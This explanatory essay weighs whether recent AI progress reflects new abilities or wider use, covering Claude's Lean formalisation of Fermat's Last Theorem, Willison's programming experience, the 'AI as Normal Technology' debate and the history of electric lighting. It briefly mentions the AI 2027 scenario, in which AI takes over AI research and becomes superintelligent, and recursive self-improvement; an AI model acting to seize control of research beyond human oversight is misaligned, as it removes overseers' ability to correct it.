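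Another result from the summer involved much less human guidance. Andrew Wiles published his 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians have wanted a computer-checked version for about twenty years. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a multi-year community effort to write one. Claude produced the first complete version in 11 days in August 2026, working largely on its own, according to Anthropic. The company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and leaves no steps unproved.

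Wiles had already proved Fermat's theorem, so Claude's task was to turn his proof into a form a computer can check. This meant supplying every step that a human reader would take for granted, and specialists had expected to spend years on it. The Fermat work is therefore an example of long, independent work on known mathematics, while the Riemann proof is an example of new mathematics done with expert help. Neither clearly shows a machine choosing an important problem and finding the solution itself.

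Some more recent claims would go further if they hold up. In his late-November roundup, Mowshowitz listed an Anthropic proof that VP is not equal to VNP, the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. A week later he mentioned an OpenAI paper that may develop a new theory rather than settle an existing question, though a dispute over what the paper should have cited has put that in doubt. It is too early to rely on either claim.

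The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, the Fermat formalisation and the two results on the zeta function withstand the objections, because people outside the companies, or widely used proof-checking software, can test them. The Navier–Stokes result is a weaker case until mathematicians settle its status and how much it draws on other people's work. Judgement on the rest of the October release has to wait until it receives the kind of scrutiny that the quasi-Riemann proof has had.

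### One programmer's year

Mathematics may be a special case. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest math problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. There is also evidence from ordinary work, though it is less dramatic and much harder to check.

*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) describes when the tools changed for Simon Willison, a programmer who has tested language models and written about them for years. His account is about his own use, so an influx of new users with easier requests can't explain why his results improved.

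He dates the first change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models. Claude Code, the harness he used for programming with Claude, was already nine months old, but he had to correct its work so often that it hardly saved him time. With Opus 4.5, the first result was usually right. Claude now succeeded more often at familiar jobs, which probably made more difference to his working day than many spectacular feats would have.

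The second came in the summer of 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Willison found that if he gave such a model a clear goal and the right tools, it could keep trying until it solved the problem. When he asked it to fix a display fault in a web browser, it built its own screenshot tool and a small logging server to investigate. This autumn he connected newer models to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. Willison calls the approach "brute force", and persistence does account for some of the success.

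Game design was the third. In August Fable 5 built Willison a game about a raccoon heist that looked good but played badly. An OpenAI model made a better one, but it became dull after 90 seconds. Willison took some comfort from this and told an audience in September that designing something fun still seemed to be a human skill. Then he asked Claude Opus 5.5, released that same month, to make a strategy game much more fun. It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result "deeply entertaining".

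His experience is not a controlled experiment, since the games were different, he was gaining practice with the tools, and nobody else scored the results. Twelve hours of testing might also have improved the August games. His testimony is worth having because he had publicly named something the models couldn't do, and changed his mind within weeks. He is still undecided whether Fable 5.2, the latest model he uses, is a fourth turning point or an ordinary improvement.

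Security is harder to judge from public evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them, and said it was too dangerous to release. Fable 5, the version released to the public in June, refuses security work. Most people's access to these abilities therefore shrank as the abilities grew. If the gains came only from wider distribution, we would expect access to have grown.

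## The view that ability grows fast and use grows slowly

The third view starts from the fact that a programmer like Willison can switch to a better model in the month it comes out, while a hospital or a law firm usually can't. Its best-known defenders are Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet and predicted that its economic effects would take decades. By "normal" they mean that those effects have to pass through people and institutions, as the effects of earlier technologies did, not that AI is minor.

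### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps that people often run together. A new method, such as the large language model, improves what computers can do. Somebody then has to build a product with it. Individuals have to start using the product, and eventually firms, professions and laws have to change around it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, set out the stages like this:

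| Stage | Example | Suitable measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The last stretch of product work; unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms; laws and norms |

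An uplift study gives some people an AI tool and others none, and compares how well they work.

The argument depends least on the limit in the first row, because Narayanan and Kapoor say impacts would be slow however much progress in methods sped up. AI researchers have converged on the same ideas before, most famously when they neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer has now dominated for most of a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of over a billion citations, in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that it is harder for new ideas to catch on in fields that publish more papers, but they say only that this "perhaps" describes AI today.

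At the product stage, the problem is getting a system to do reliably what it can already do. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). That is impressive in a demonstration but too unreliable for booking travel. Developers can train the mistakes away, but Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the training has to happen on real tasks, where mistakes cost money or hurt people. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round.

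Epic's tool for predicting sepsis is an example of why safety slows adoption in hospitals. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had partly copied the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 examples of decisions based on predictions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime. Most of the predictions relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers.

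Adaptation is the slowest stage and the hardest to forecast. Factory owners took decades to redesign their buildings around electric power. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

The table also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks as a guide to AI's economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. The tasks that would change the profession most if AI could do them, such as preparing a legal filing, are the hardest to score because they have no single correct answer. This objection is weaker for the Riemann proof, which was real work for mathematicians, but no program can check a court filing the way Lean checks a proof.

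### Fast progress is part of the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, though people often take the two for sceptics about those capabilities. Even Mounk's interview with Narayanan is titled *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, although Narayanan says in it that AI may transform the world on the scale of electricity.

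The confusion grew after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025 and interest in the essay surged. Larson drew support from the disappointment, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they wrote that readers whom GPT-5 had nudged towards their view might not have understood it. They expect slow impacts "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. They counted GPT-5 as a success because its automatic choice of model made it easier to use.

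They can therefore accept everything in the previous section, from the Fermat formalisation to the Riemann proof, without changing their view. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, economic figures would stay weak for years after a real advance, so weak figures are poor evidence that AI's abilities are old.

### The most aggressive adopters

The fullest reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, came later in 2025 from Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. The group had also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace.

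Alexander and his colleagues interpret the sepsis case differently. To adopt Epic's tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire specialists and train its staff. A doctor who wants a language model's opinion just types in the treatment plan. Alexander, a doctor, says he and a growing number of his medical colleagues do this regularly. Language models can spread through a profession without any institution deciding to adopt them, because they are so general and people can talk to them as they would to an assistant.

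This is a good objection to using the sepsis tool as a model for how chatbots spread, but a weaker account of what happens next. A doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot still makes the decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that deployment is not diffusion, because how often people use a system, and for what, matters more than how many have access to it. The two sides disagree even about current use. Alexander's group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

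Alexander and his colleagues also reject the lesson that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from self-driving cars. They argue that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades, since some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. AI systems took longer because they needed far more examples than people do, and future systems may need fewer. LeCun uses almost the same comparison to show how limited today's AI is. Both uses are fair, because teenagers show that faster learning is possible, and machines haven't achieved it. A system that learned from fewer examples would also make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. That would raise the speed limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe, though regulators would still want proof that the system was safe.

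Their largest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Alexander's group expects this loop to begin within two to ten years. It would start inside AI companies, where most of the obstacles in the table disappear because the developer is also the user, the staff are experts and there is little regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gradual increase in automated research, without a sudden jump. The AI Futures team replies that its forecast has no jump either, and that a smooth curve can still rise very fast.

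As for herding, one of them told a reader of the AI Futures Project's post that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every year. If so, sticking with the transformer hasn't stopped researchers from improving it.

### Whose crux is it?

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point. They wrote in their guide that he "mostly talks past us" because the points he saw as central to the disagreement were not central for them. He was surprised that they had said so little about self-improvement. They explained that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, developing a drug with a better model would still require waiting for a trial to finish.

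This is a reasonable answer about drug trials, but they don't hold to it consistently. In a footnote to the same guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. That makes recursive self-improvement at least partly a crux. By July 2026 Narayanan had moved the qualification into his main argument. In a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, which he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

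### What each side would expect to see

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, is more useful than the exchange of essays because Cotra kept asking him what would change his mind. They settled on several observations.

Narayanan said it would count strongly against his speed limit if developers could train a model on games, code and simulations, and it then handled messy jobs such as booking flights. Cotra proposed another test: an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, but too slowly and expensively to sell. Narayanan said that would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

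Some of the 2026 evidence supports Cotra's view. In May, Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the claim in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Google had not released the prompt, code or logs, or reported any check on whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems available online. Yet they concluded that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task without getting stuck. That is a substantial concession from people who had emphasised unreliability a year earlier. But mistakes in a trial operating system do little harm, and Narayanan's doubts were mainly about tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

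Better evidence will require better tests, and Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) proposed some in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Models had begun to reach top scores on most major benchmarks, but those scores didn't show whether they could ship a real product, run a scientific experiment from start to finish or get something done through a government office. An open-world evaluation gives an agent a long, messy real-world task of this kind. Such tests are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so researchers study a few runs closely, and a single success is weak evidence of reliability.

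Cotra's most important proposal concerned the AI companies themselves. Narayanan said it would "substantially change my views" if outsiders could see inside these companies and found AI systems leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the extra year's progress to AI help with programming, but stressed that this was very uncertain. The evidence is also hard for anyone else to check, because Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful parts. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, Anthropic also warned prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically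 faster progress due to AI.

These findings show that AI is speeding up research at one company, but not the deference that Cotra described, since METR found that AI still worked mainly as an assistant there. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues reported in July that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. An August essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, listed in their index *At a glance*, concludes in its title that agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research". Faster research also doesn't necessarily lead to runaway progress. The futurist Ramez Naam calculated in September that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he also warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

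Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who still occasionally meets Fortune 100 companies that don't use coding agents at all. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the pattern of 2026, with rapid change inside AI companies and slow change elsewhere, but so did Cotra. She had said she was most worried about a world in which the outside effects come late because companies use AI almost entirely to build better AI. The two sides disagree about what follows this pattern.

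### Can the thesis be refuted?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that their thesis seems "almost tautological" to many readers. In its most general form, the thesis is that a long chain of causes connects an AI system's abilities to its effects on society, and that people can intervene along the way. Few people would deny this, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute it. The word "normal" adds to the problem. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan expects AI to automate a large and growing share of human work, which the post's writer considers highly abnormal.

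Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis becomes testable when they say how fast change will come. If AI displaced most office workers within three or four years, they would be wrong, even if the displacement had passed through all four stages. Alexander's group, which wrote *AI 2027*, complains that Narayanan and Kapoor won't give dates. But when the group asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025.

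Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions are bolder than anything in the core thesis, but they will be hard to judge. A chatbot that raised more for charity than a professional fundraiser wouldn't settle the second, because people often give to charity willingly. The human standard also changes over time. Alexander argued that the best human forecasters have improved repeatedly since the 1980s, so there is no reason to think they have reached a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was their point, since people improve by using better tools, including AI. That may be true, but the more AI the human team can use, the less we can learn from its performance about what AI can't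 do.

Their argument about speed also leaves out some of the most serious effects. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of jobs but not their calm about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May 2026 that their arguments about jobs and about these threats had always been separate, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The effect of a new ability on these threats depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. A model like Claude Mythos could therefore have large effects long before most firms learn to use it.

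The claim that AI will take decades to change the economy is based mainly on comparisons with earlier technologies such as electricity. Alexander's group thinks AI is too different from those technologies for the comparisons to hold.

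## What the history of electric lighting shows

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedents is the electric factory, but electric lighting came first. In *How Will AI Shape Our Future?*, Mark Mills (2025) looks to the invention of lighting for a clue about AI. Lighting is a good case because we can measure how good a lamp is with a light meter, without knowing how many homes have one. We can therefore ask whether people gained from each advance because lamps improved or because electricity reached more homes.

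### Seventy years before the bulb

Humphry Davy, an English chemist, produced both main kinds of electric light before 1810. In 1802 he passed a current through strips of metal and carbon until they glowed, which is how a filament bulb works. In 1809 he touched two carbon rods together and pulled them apart, producing a brilliant flame across the gap, which he called an arc. But the first commercial electric light, an arc lamp in an English lighthouse, did not appear until 1862 (Schroeder, 1923, *History of Electric Light*).

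In the years between, electric lighting mainly lacked a good supply of current. Davy depended on batteries, which were expensive and ran down. In 1831 Michael Faraday discovered that moving a wire near a magnet generates electricity, the principle of the dynamo, but engineers needed several more decades to build dynamos that could power lamps cheaply. The earliest large gain therefore came from the dynamo rather than from the lamp or the wire.

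Arc lighting then spread quickly. In 1876, Paul Jablochkoff invented a simple arc lamp that lit the boulevards of Paris. The University of Kent's *Lightbulb Moment* dates the first electric streetlights there to 1878. In the United States, 2,264 of Charles Brush's arc lamps were in use by 1880, according to Brush Electric History. But an arc was far too bright for a living room, and engineers had long discussed how to "subdivide" the electric light into smaller lights.

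### A lamp designed for the wire

Inventors had been trying to make a practical glowing lamp since at least 1840, when William Grove demonstrated one with a platinum burner. Frederick De Moleyns patented another in 1841, and J. W. Starr invented a carbon one in 1845. Thomas Edison in America and Joseph Swan in Britain produced their carbon filament lamps around 1879, nearly forty years after Grove's demonstration. Schroeder credits Edison with combining a carbon filament of high electrical resistance, a high vacuum and an all-glass globe. The vacuum stopped the carbon from burning up, and the high resistance solved a problem with the wires.

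A lamp's power is the voltage multiplied by the current, but the heat wasted in the wires grows with the square of the current. A 100-watt lamp needs 10 amps at 10 volts but only 1 amp at 100 volts, so the same wire wastes a hundredth as much heat at the higher voltage. Resistance is voltage divided by current, so the 10-volt lamp must have a resistance of 1 ohm and the 100-volt lamp 100 ohms. With high-resistance lamps, Edison could supply a whole neighbourhood through copper wires thin enough to afford. He connected the lamps in parallel, as The Marginalian (2013) describes, so that one failure would not put out the rest.

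This makes it hard to say whether the gain of 1879 was a better lamp or a longer wire, because Edison designed the lamp so that the wire could be longer. An early indoor bulb gave the light of only 10 to 20 candles, far less than an arc lamp, but people preferred it because it suited their rooms. Contractors later preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a much larger GPT-3 for a similar reason.

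Edison also needed customers within reach of a generator. The first commercially successful filament system on land was installed in Joseph Hinds's engraving works in New York in 1881. Serving a whole district cost much more. The banker J. P. Morgan and other investors paid for a power station, and on 4 September 1882 Edison turned on the lights across about a square mile of Lower Manhattan from Morgan's offices. Kestenbaum and Goldstein, who tell the story for American public radio, point out that the bulb alone could not have produced cheap light. Edison also needed patents, a company and people willing to risk a lot of money. The district gained electric light that afternoon because it was wired to a generator, not because the lamp had improved.

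His new customers already had artificial light. Gas was well established in most cities, with pipes running from a central station to homes, offices and street lamps. It heated and polluted the air, and its light was yellow, but it worked. Electric light was a better way to do a familiar job, much as the transformer was a better way to do machine translation.

### Wires and filaments, 1886 to the 1920s

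Sending electricity farther also required invention. In 1886 William Stanley devised an alternating-current system that raised the voltage for transmission and lowered it again near the customer. It saved copper for the same reason that Edison's high-resistance lamp did, and power companies adopted it wherever they had to send electricity long distances. Engineers had to solve this hard technical problem before most customers could have the existing lamp, so its wider use depended on more than sales and patience.

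Even so, homes were wired slowly. In 1899, twenty years after Edison's lamp, only 3% of American homes and 8% of homes in cities had electric lighting (David 1990). The share did not reach half until the 1920s.

The lamp changed a great deal during the wait. A hotter filament gives off more of its energy as visible light, so inventors looked for materials that could survive higher temperatures. Willis Whitney's Gem lamp of 1905, which used carbon filaments baked in a furnace, was 25% more efficient than the ordinary carbon lamp. Tantalum filaments followed in 1906 and tungsten filaments in 1907. William Coolidge worked out how to draw tungsten into wire, and lamps made with it went on sale in 1911. Irving Langmuir's bulb of 1913 was filled with gas, which slows the evaporation of the hot metal. The efficiency of electric lamps rose fivefold between 1879 and 1913, according to Visualizing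 Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*.

A household that already had electricity could gain just by screwing in one of the new lamps, but most households gained from getting electricity and better lamps at the same time. By the time half of American homes had electric light, bulbs gave roughly five times as much light for the same electricity as Edison's first ones. Describing those forty years as the spread of an 1879 invention would account for the wiring but leave out how much the lamps had improved.

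### The price of light

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994, published as a book chapter in 1996), the Yale economist William Nordhaus measured the improvement in lighting by calculating the price of light itself instead of the price of candles, kerosene or bulbs. He lit a primitive oil lamp in his dining room and measured its light with a light meter.

His unit is the lumen-hour, the light from a source of one lumen burning for an hour. An old-fashioned 60-watt bulb gives about 860 lumens. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists his estimates of how much light each device produces from a given amount of energy:

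| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Candle made from whale wax | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town-gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

For an electric lamp, the running cost follows from two numbers:

cost per 1,000 lumen-hours = price per kilowatt-hour / lumens per watt

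A lamp that gives 10 lumens per watt uses 100 watt-hours, or a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, to produce 1,000 lumen-hours. The user pays a tenth of the price of a kilowatt-hour for that light. This calculation leaves out the cost of the bulb.

Suppose electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and lamps give 3 lumens per watt. A thousand lumen-hours then cost 4 cents. If electricity halves in price and lamps become four times as efficient, the cost falls to half a cent, an eighth of what it was. Cheaper electricity alone would have cut it to 2 cents, and better lamps alone to 1 cent. We can separate the two causes by counting halvings. The price of light halved three times, once because of the electricity and twice because of the lamps. This method counts a more efficient power station as cheaper electricity, even though it is also a technical advance.

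The same method works for real history. Between 1300 and 2000, the price of energy for lighting in the United Kingdom fell tenfold, while the efficiency of lighting rose nearly 1,400-fold. Visualizing Energy puts the resulting fall in the price of light at nearly 12,000-fold (multiplying the rounded factors gives slightly more). Measured in halvings of the price, about three quarters of the fall came from efficiency.

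Three quarters of the gain cannot simply be credited to invention, because efficiency in this series is an average over all the light that people used, so it also rises when they switch from one source to another. Suppose a town's gas lamps give 500 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour and its electric lamps give 5,000. If a tenth of its lighting energy is electric, the average is 950. If the electric share rises to half, the average is 2,750, nearly three times as high, even though the lamps themselves are no more efficient.

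According to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, switching to a new source of light mattered more in Britain than improvements within each source. Candles improved from 28 to 80 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour between 1700 and 1900, and gas from 68 to 880 between 1800 and 1950, but moving from gas to electricity raised the figure into the thousands. People could switch to electricity only after the electric lamp had been invented and their homes had been wired. An average over all users can't separate the effect of the invention from the effect of its spread. To do that, we would need the efficiency of the best lamp on sale each year, the equivalent of what the AI debate calls the frontier.

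Nordhaus also measured the price of light in labour. He found that a day's wages in ancient Babylon bought enough lamp oil to light a room for about 10 minutes. A day's wages bought about 5 hours of light with kerosene in the nineteenth century, and about 20,000 hours by the early 1990s. The amount of light a day's wages could buy therefore rose thirtyfold over nearly 4,000 years, then 4,000-fold in little more than a century.

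Light also became much more affordable in the years when American homes were getting electricity. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, a 60-hour week of hard labour paid for 10 days of continuous bright light in 1900 and more than five months in 1920, a gain of about 15 times. Even if all of the fivefold gain in lamp efficiency since 1879 had come in those two decades, a further factor of about three must have come from other sources, presumably cheaper electricity and higher pay.

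### What the price indexes missed

Governments use price indexes to work out how much of a rise in spending is a rise in real output. A conventional index follows the prices of the things people buy. If a new bulb costs the same as the old one and electricity costs the same as before, the index shows no change, even when the new bulb gives five times the light, so the price of light has fallen by 80%. The index can also miss a fall in the price of light when a household replaces its kerosene lamp with an electric one.

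Nordhaus estimated that these omissions had caused conventional indexes to overstate the growth in the price of light since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. That is an error of nearly 4% a year over about 190 years, large enough to hide most of the improvement. He concluded that real wages and output may have grown much faster than official history suggests.

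The statistics missed much of one of the clearest technical improvements on record, so flat statistics are poor evidence that nothing has improved. But Nordhaus could show the error only because he had an independent measure, taken with a light meter. Without it, the claim that the statistics were missing something would have been a guess, as it often is when people make it about AI.

As light became cheaper, people also used far more of it. In *Seven centuries of energy services*, Fouquet and Pearson (2006) found that light in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800. Income per head was 15 times higher, but the use of light per head was 6,500 times higher. Total use rose 25,000-fold, of which population growth accounted for a factor of only about four. A count of households with lighting would have missed nearly all of this growth, since almost every household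 already had a candle in 1800.

### Why factories took forty years

Electricity's economic effects came late, and more from motors than from lamps. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo. In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

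A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, with machines stacked on several floors around it and connected by belts that all turned at the same speed, as History News Network explains. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, kept the belts, and gained little. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-story factories and arrange the machines to suit the flow of work.

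*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes at length David's explanation for the delay, which is that the old factories still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam-powered plant would have lost money by scrapping it. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design electric factories for different industries and places, which they could learn only by building them.

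Electric motors largely replaced steam engines in factories within about three decades. Steam engines provided about 80% of the power for machinery around 1900, and electric motors provided about 78% in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory (Devine, 1983). Productivity then grew faster. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which measures output relative to the labour and capital used, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, as David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. At those rates, productivity rose by over 60% in ten years, compared with less than 35% in the previous thirty.

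The timing fits David's account but doesn't prove that electricity caused the surge. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), points out that productivity grew across many sectors in the 1920s. He thinks America's willingness to let new businesses destroy old ones might explain this growth better than electricity or the car.

In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified in the early 1900s raised their output and productivity compared with those who did not. So electricity probably did make factories more productive, though we can't tell from one state how much of the national surge this explains. Damron also traces some of the delay to electricity transmission and financial markets, which means some factories, like homes, were waiting for a power line or for the money to connect to one.

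### Old principles and late effects

LeCun said that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. A critic in 1882 could have said the same of Edison's lamp, since Davy had made carbon glow eighty years earlier. The critic would have been largely right about the principle, but wrong to expect that the next forty years would bring only more customers. Lamps improved while the wires spread, so growth in the number of people with electric light was not evidence that lamps had stopped improving. Likewise, growth in the number of AI users is not evidence that AI has stopped improving.

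David's history is also evidence against the claim that AI can't be a major invention because its effects on productivity are hard to find. Pethokoukis made this counterargument about ChatGPT in January 2023, when the chatbot was two months old. But the counterargument doesn't show that AI is a major invention, because a weak invention also leaves no trace in the productivity figures. People compare AI with electricity partly because they know that electricity succeeded. Schroeder's chronology also includes less successful inventions, such as the Moore tube of 1904 and the osmium lamp of 1905. Both reached the market, but better lamps soon overtook them.

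The history also doesn't give a timetable for AI. David noted that people in 1990 were about as far from the first microprocessor as people in 1900 had been from Edison's lamp. American productivity took off later in the 1990s, which seemed to prove him right, but that was about 25 years after the microprocessor, whereas electricity had taken about 40. These precedents differ and AI has no agreed starting date, so dates projected from them are very unreliable. A delay of 25 to 40 years would put the main effects between 2042 and 2057 if counted from the transformer in 2017, or between 2037 and 2052 if counted from deep neural networks in 2012. David warned in a longer version of his paper, David (1989), that the analogy with computers would have many limitations if taken very literally.

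### Where AI is unlike a lamp

Unlike AI, electric light needed a new network. Edison had to pay for a power station and lay wires before he could light one square mile, and after twenty years 97% of American homes had no electric lighting. ChatGPT's first users already had computers, phones and internet connections, and within three years hundreds of millions of people were using AI every week. These figures don't measure the same thing, since using a chatbot once a week is a much smaller commitment than wiring a house. Even so, the slow wiring of homes is a poor guide to how fast people can start using AI.

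The factory is a better guide to what happens afterwards. An internet connection doesn't reorganise a hospital or a law firm, any more than a new motor rearranged the machines in a factory. AI has largely avoided the delay that homes faced in 1899, but organisations that adopt it still face the delay of reorganising their work, as factory owners did.

AI also differs from electric lighting in how much it changes as it spreads. Lamps improved fivefold over 34 years, or slightly less than 5% a year, and the newer lamps did the same job as the older ones. A factory owner who redesigned a plant around electric motors in 1920 could expect the design to remain useful for many years, but a company that reorganises its work around an AI system may find a year later that a newer system no longer needs the checks and procedures the company designed. Willison had to correct Claude Code constantly at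 first, but those corrections became mostly unnecessary within its first year.

This could make adoption slower or faster. Companies may put off expensive changes until the technology settles down, as a sensible factory owner might have done if motors had changed completely every year. But a better system may also fit into the old way of working with less redesign, which is roughly what Alexander's group expects. Improvements also reach users more easily, since a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot for every user at once, whereas each household had to buy the tungsten bulb. Electric lighting provides no good precedent for either effect.

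The comparison is weakest on new abilities. Nordhaus noted that most of what people buy today includes things that nobody produced in 1800, and some that nobody had imagined. He chose light because people have wanted it in every period, so he could compare a Babylonian lamp with a fluorescent bulb in the same units. Light is therefore a good case for studying how an existing service improves, but we can learn little from it about whether a technology can do something new.

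Even so, more light eventually made new experiences possible. According to The Marginalian, well-lit streets were new in the nineteenth century, though well-lit rooms were not. People who think AI has mostly just become more widely used could fairly cite this as a case where a large increase in quantity changed daily life without a new principle. But streets became brighter by adding lamps, each of which already produced some light.

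Nordhaus's method has the same restriction. Researchers can use it to track what it costs each year to reach a given score, but only once an AI system can reach that score. There is no 2022 price for formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, because as far as anyone knows, no AI system at that time could have done it for any amount of money.

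## Whether the gains come from new methods or more computing

Wider use can't account for a result like Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, but much more computing power might. Many people who call AI an existing technology mean that developers spent far more on computing power to run methods they already had. How much of the progress this view explains depends on how much came from that spending rather than from better methods.

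### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute. Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Effective compute multiplies it by the gain in how efficiently algorithms use those operations:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

A method that reaches the same result with a third of the operations is worth as much as a computer three times the size. Suppose a developer uses 5 times as much computing each year, and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so they can divide the credit, as counting halvings did for the price of light:

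ln 5 / ln 15 = 1.61 / 2.71 ≈ 59%

On these round numbers, computing accounts for about 59% of the growth and algorithms for 41%.

The definition assumes that the old method could have reached the same result with enough computing. If it couldn't have, the efficiency gain has no finite value, just as a rise in success rate from zero can't be expressed as a multiple.

### Estimating the contribution of methods

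Anson Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 test results on two standard collections of text, for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, its date and the amount of training data. When a later model predicts text better than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of data, they attribute the improvement to better methods.

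"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95% interval is wide, running from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3 times a year down to 1.8. The paper also concluded that growth in computing contributed more than better methods over the period.

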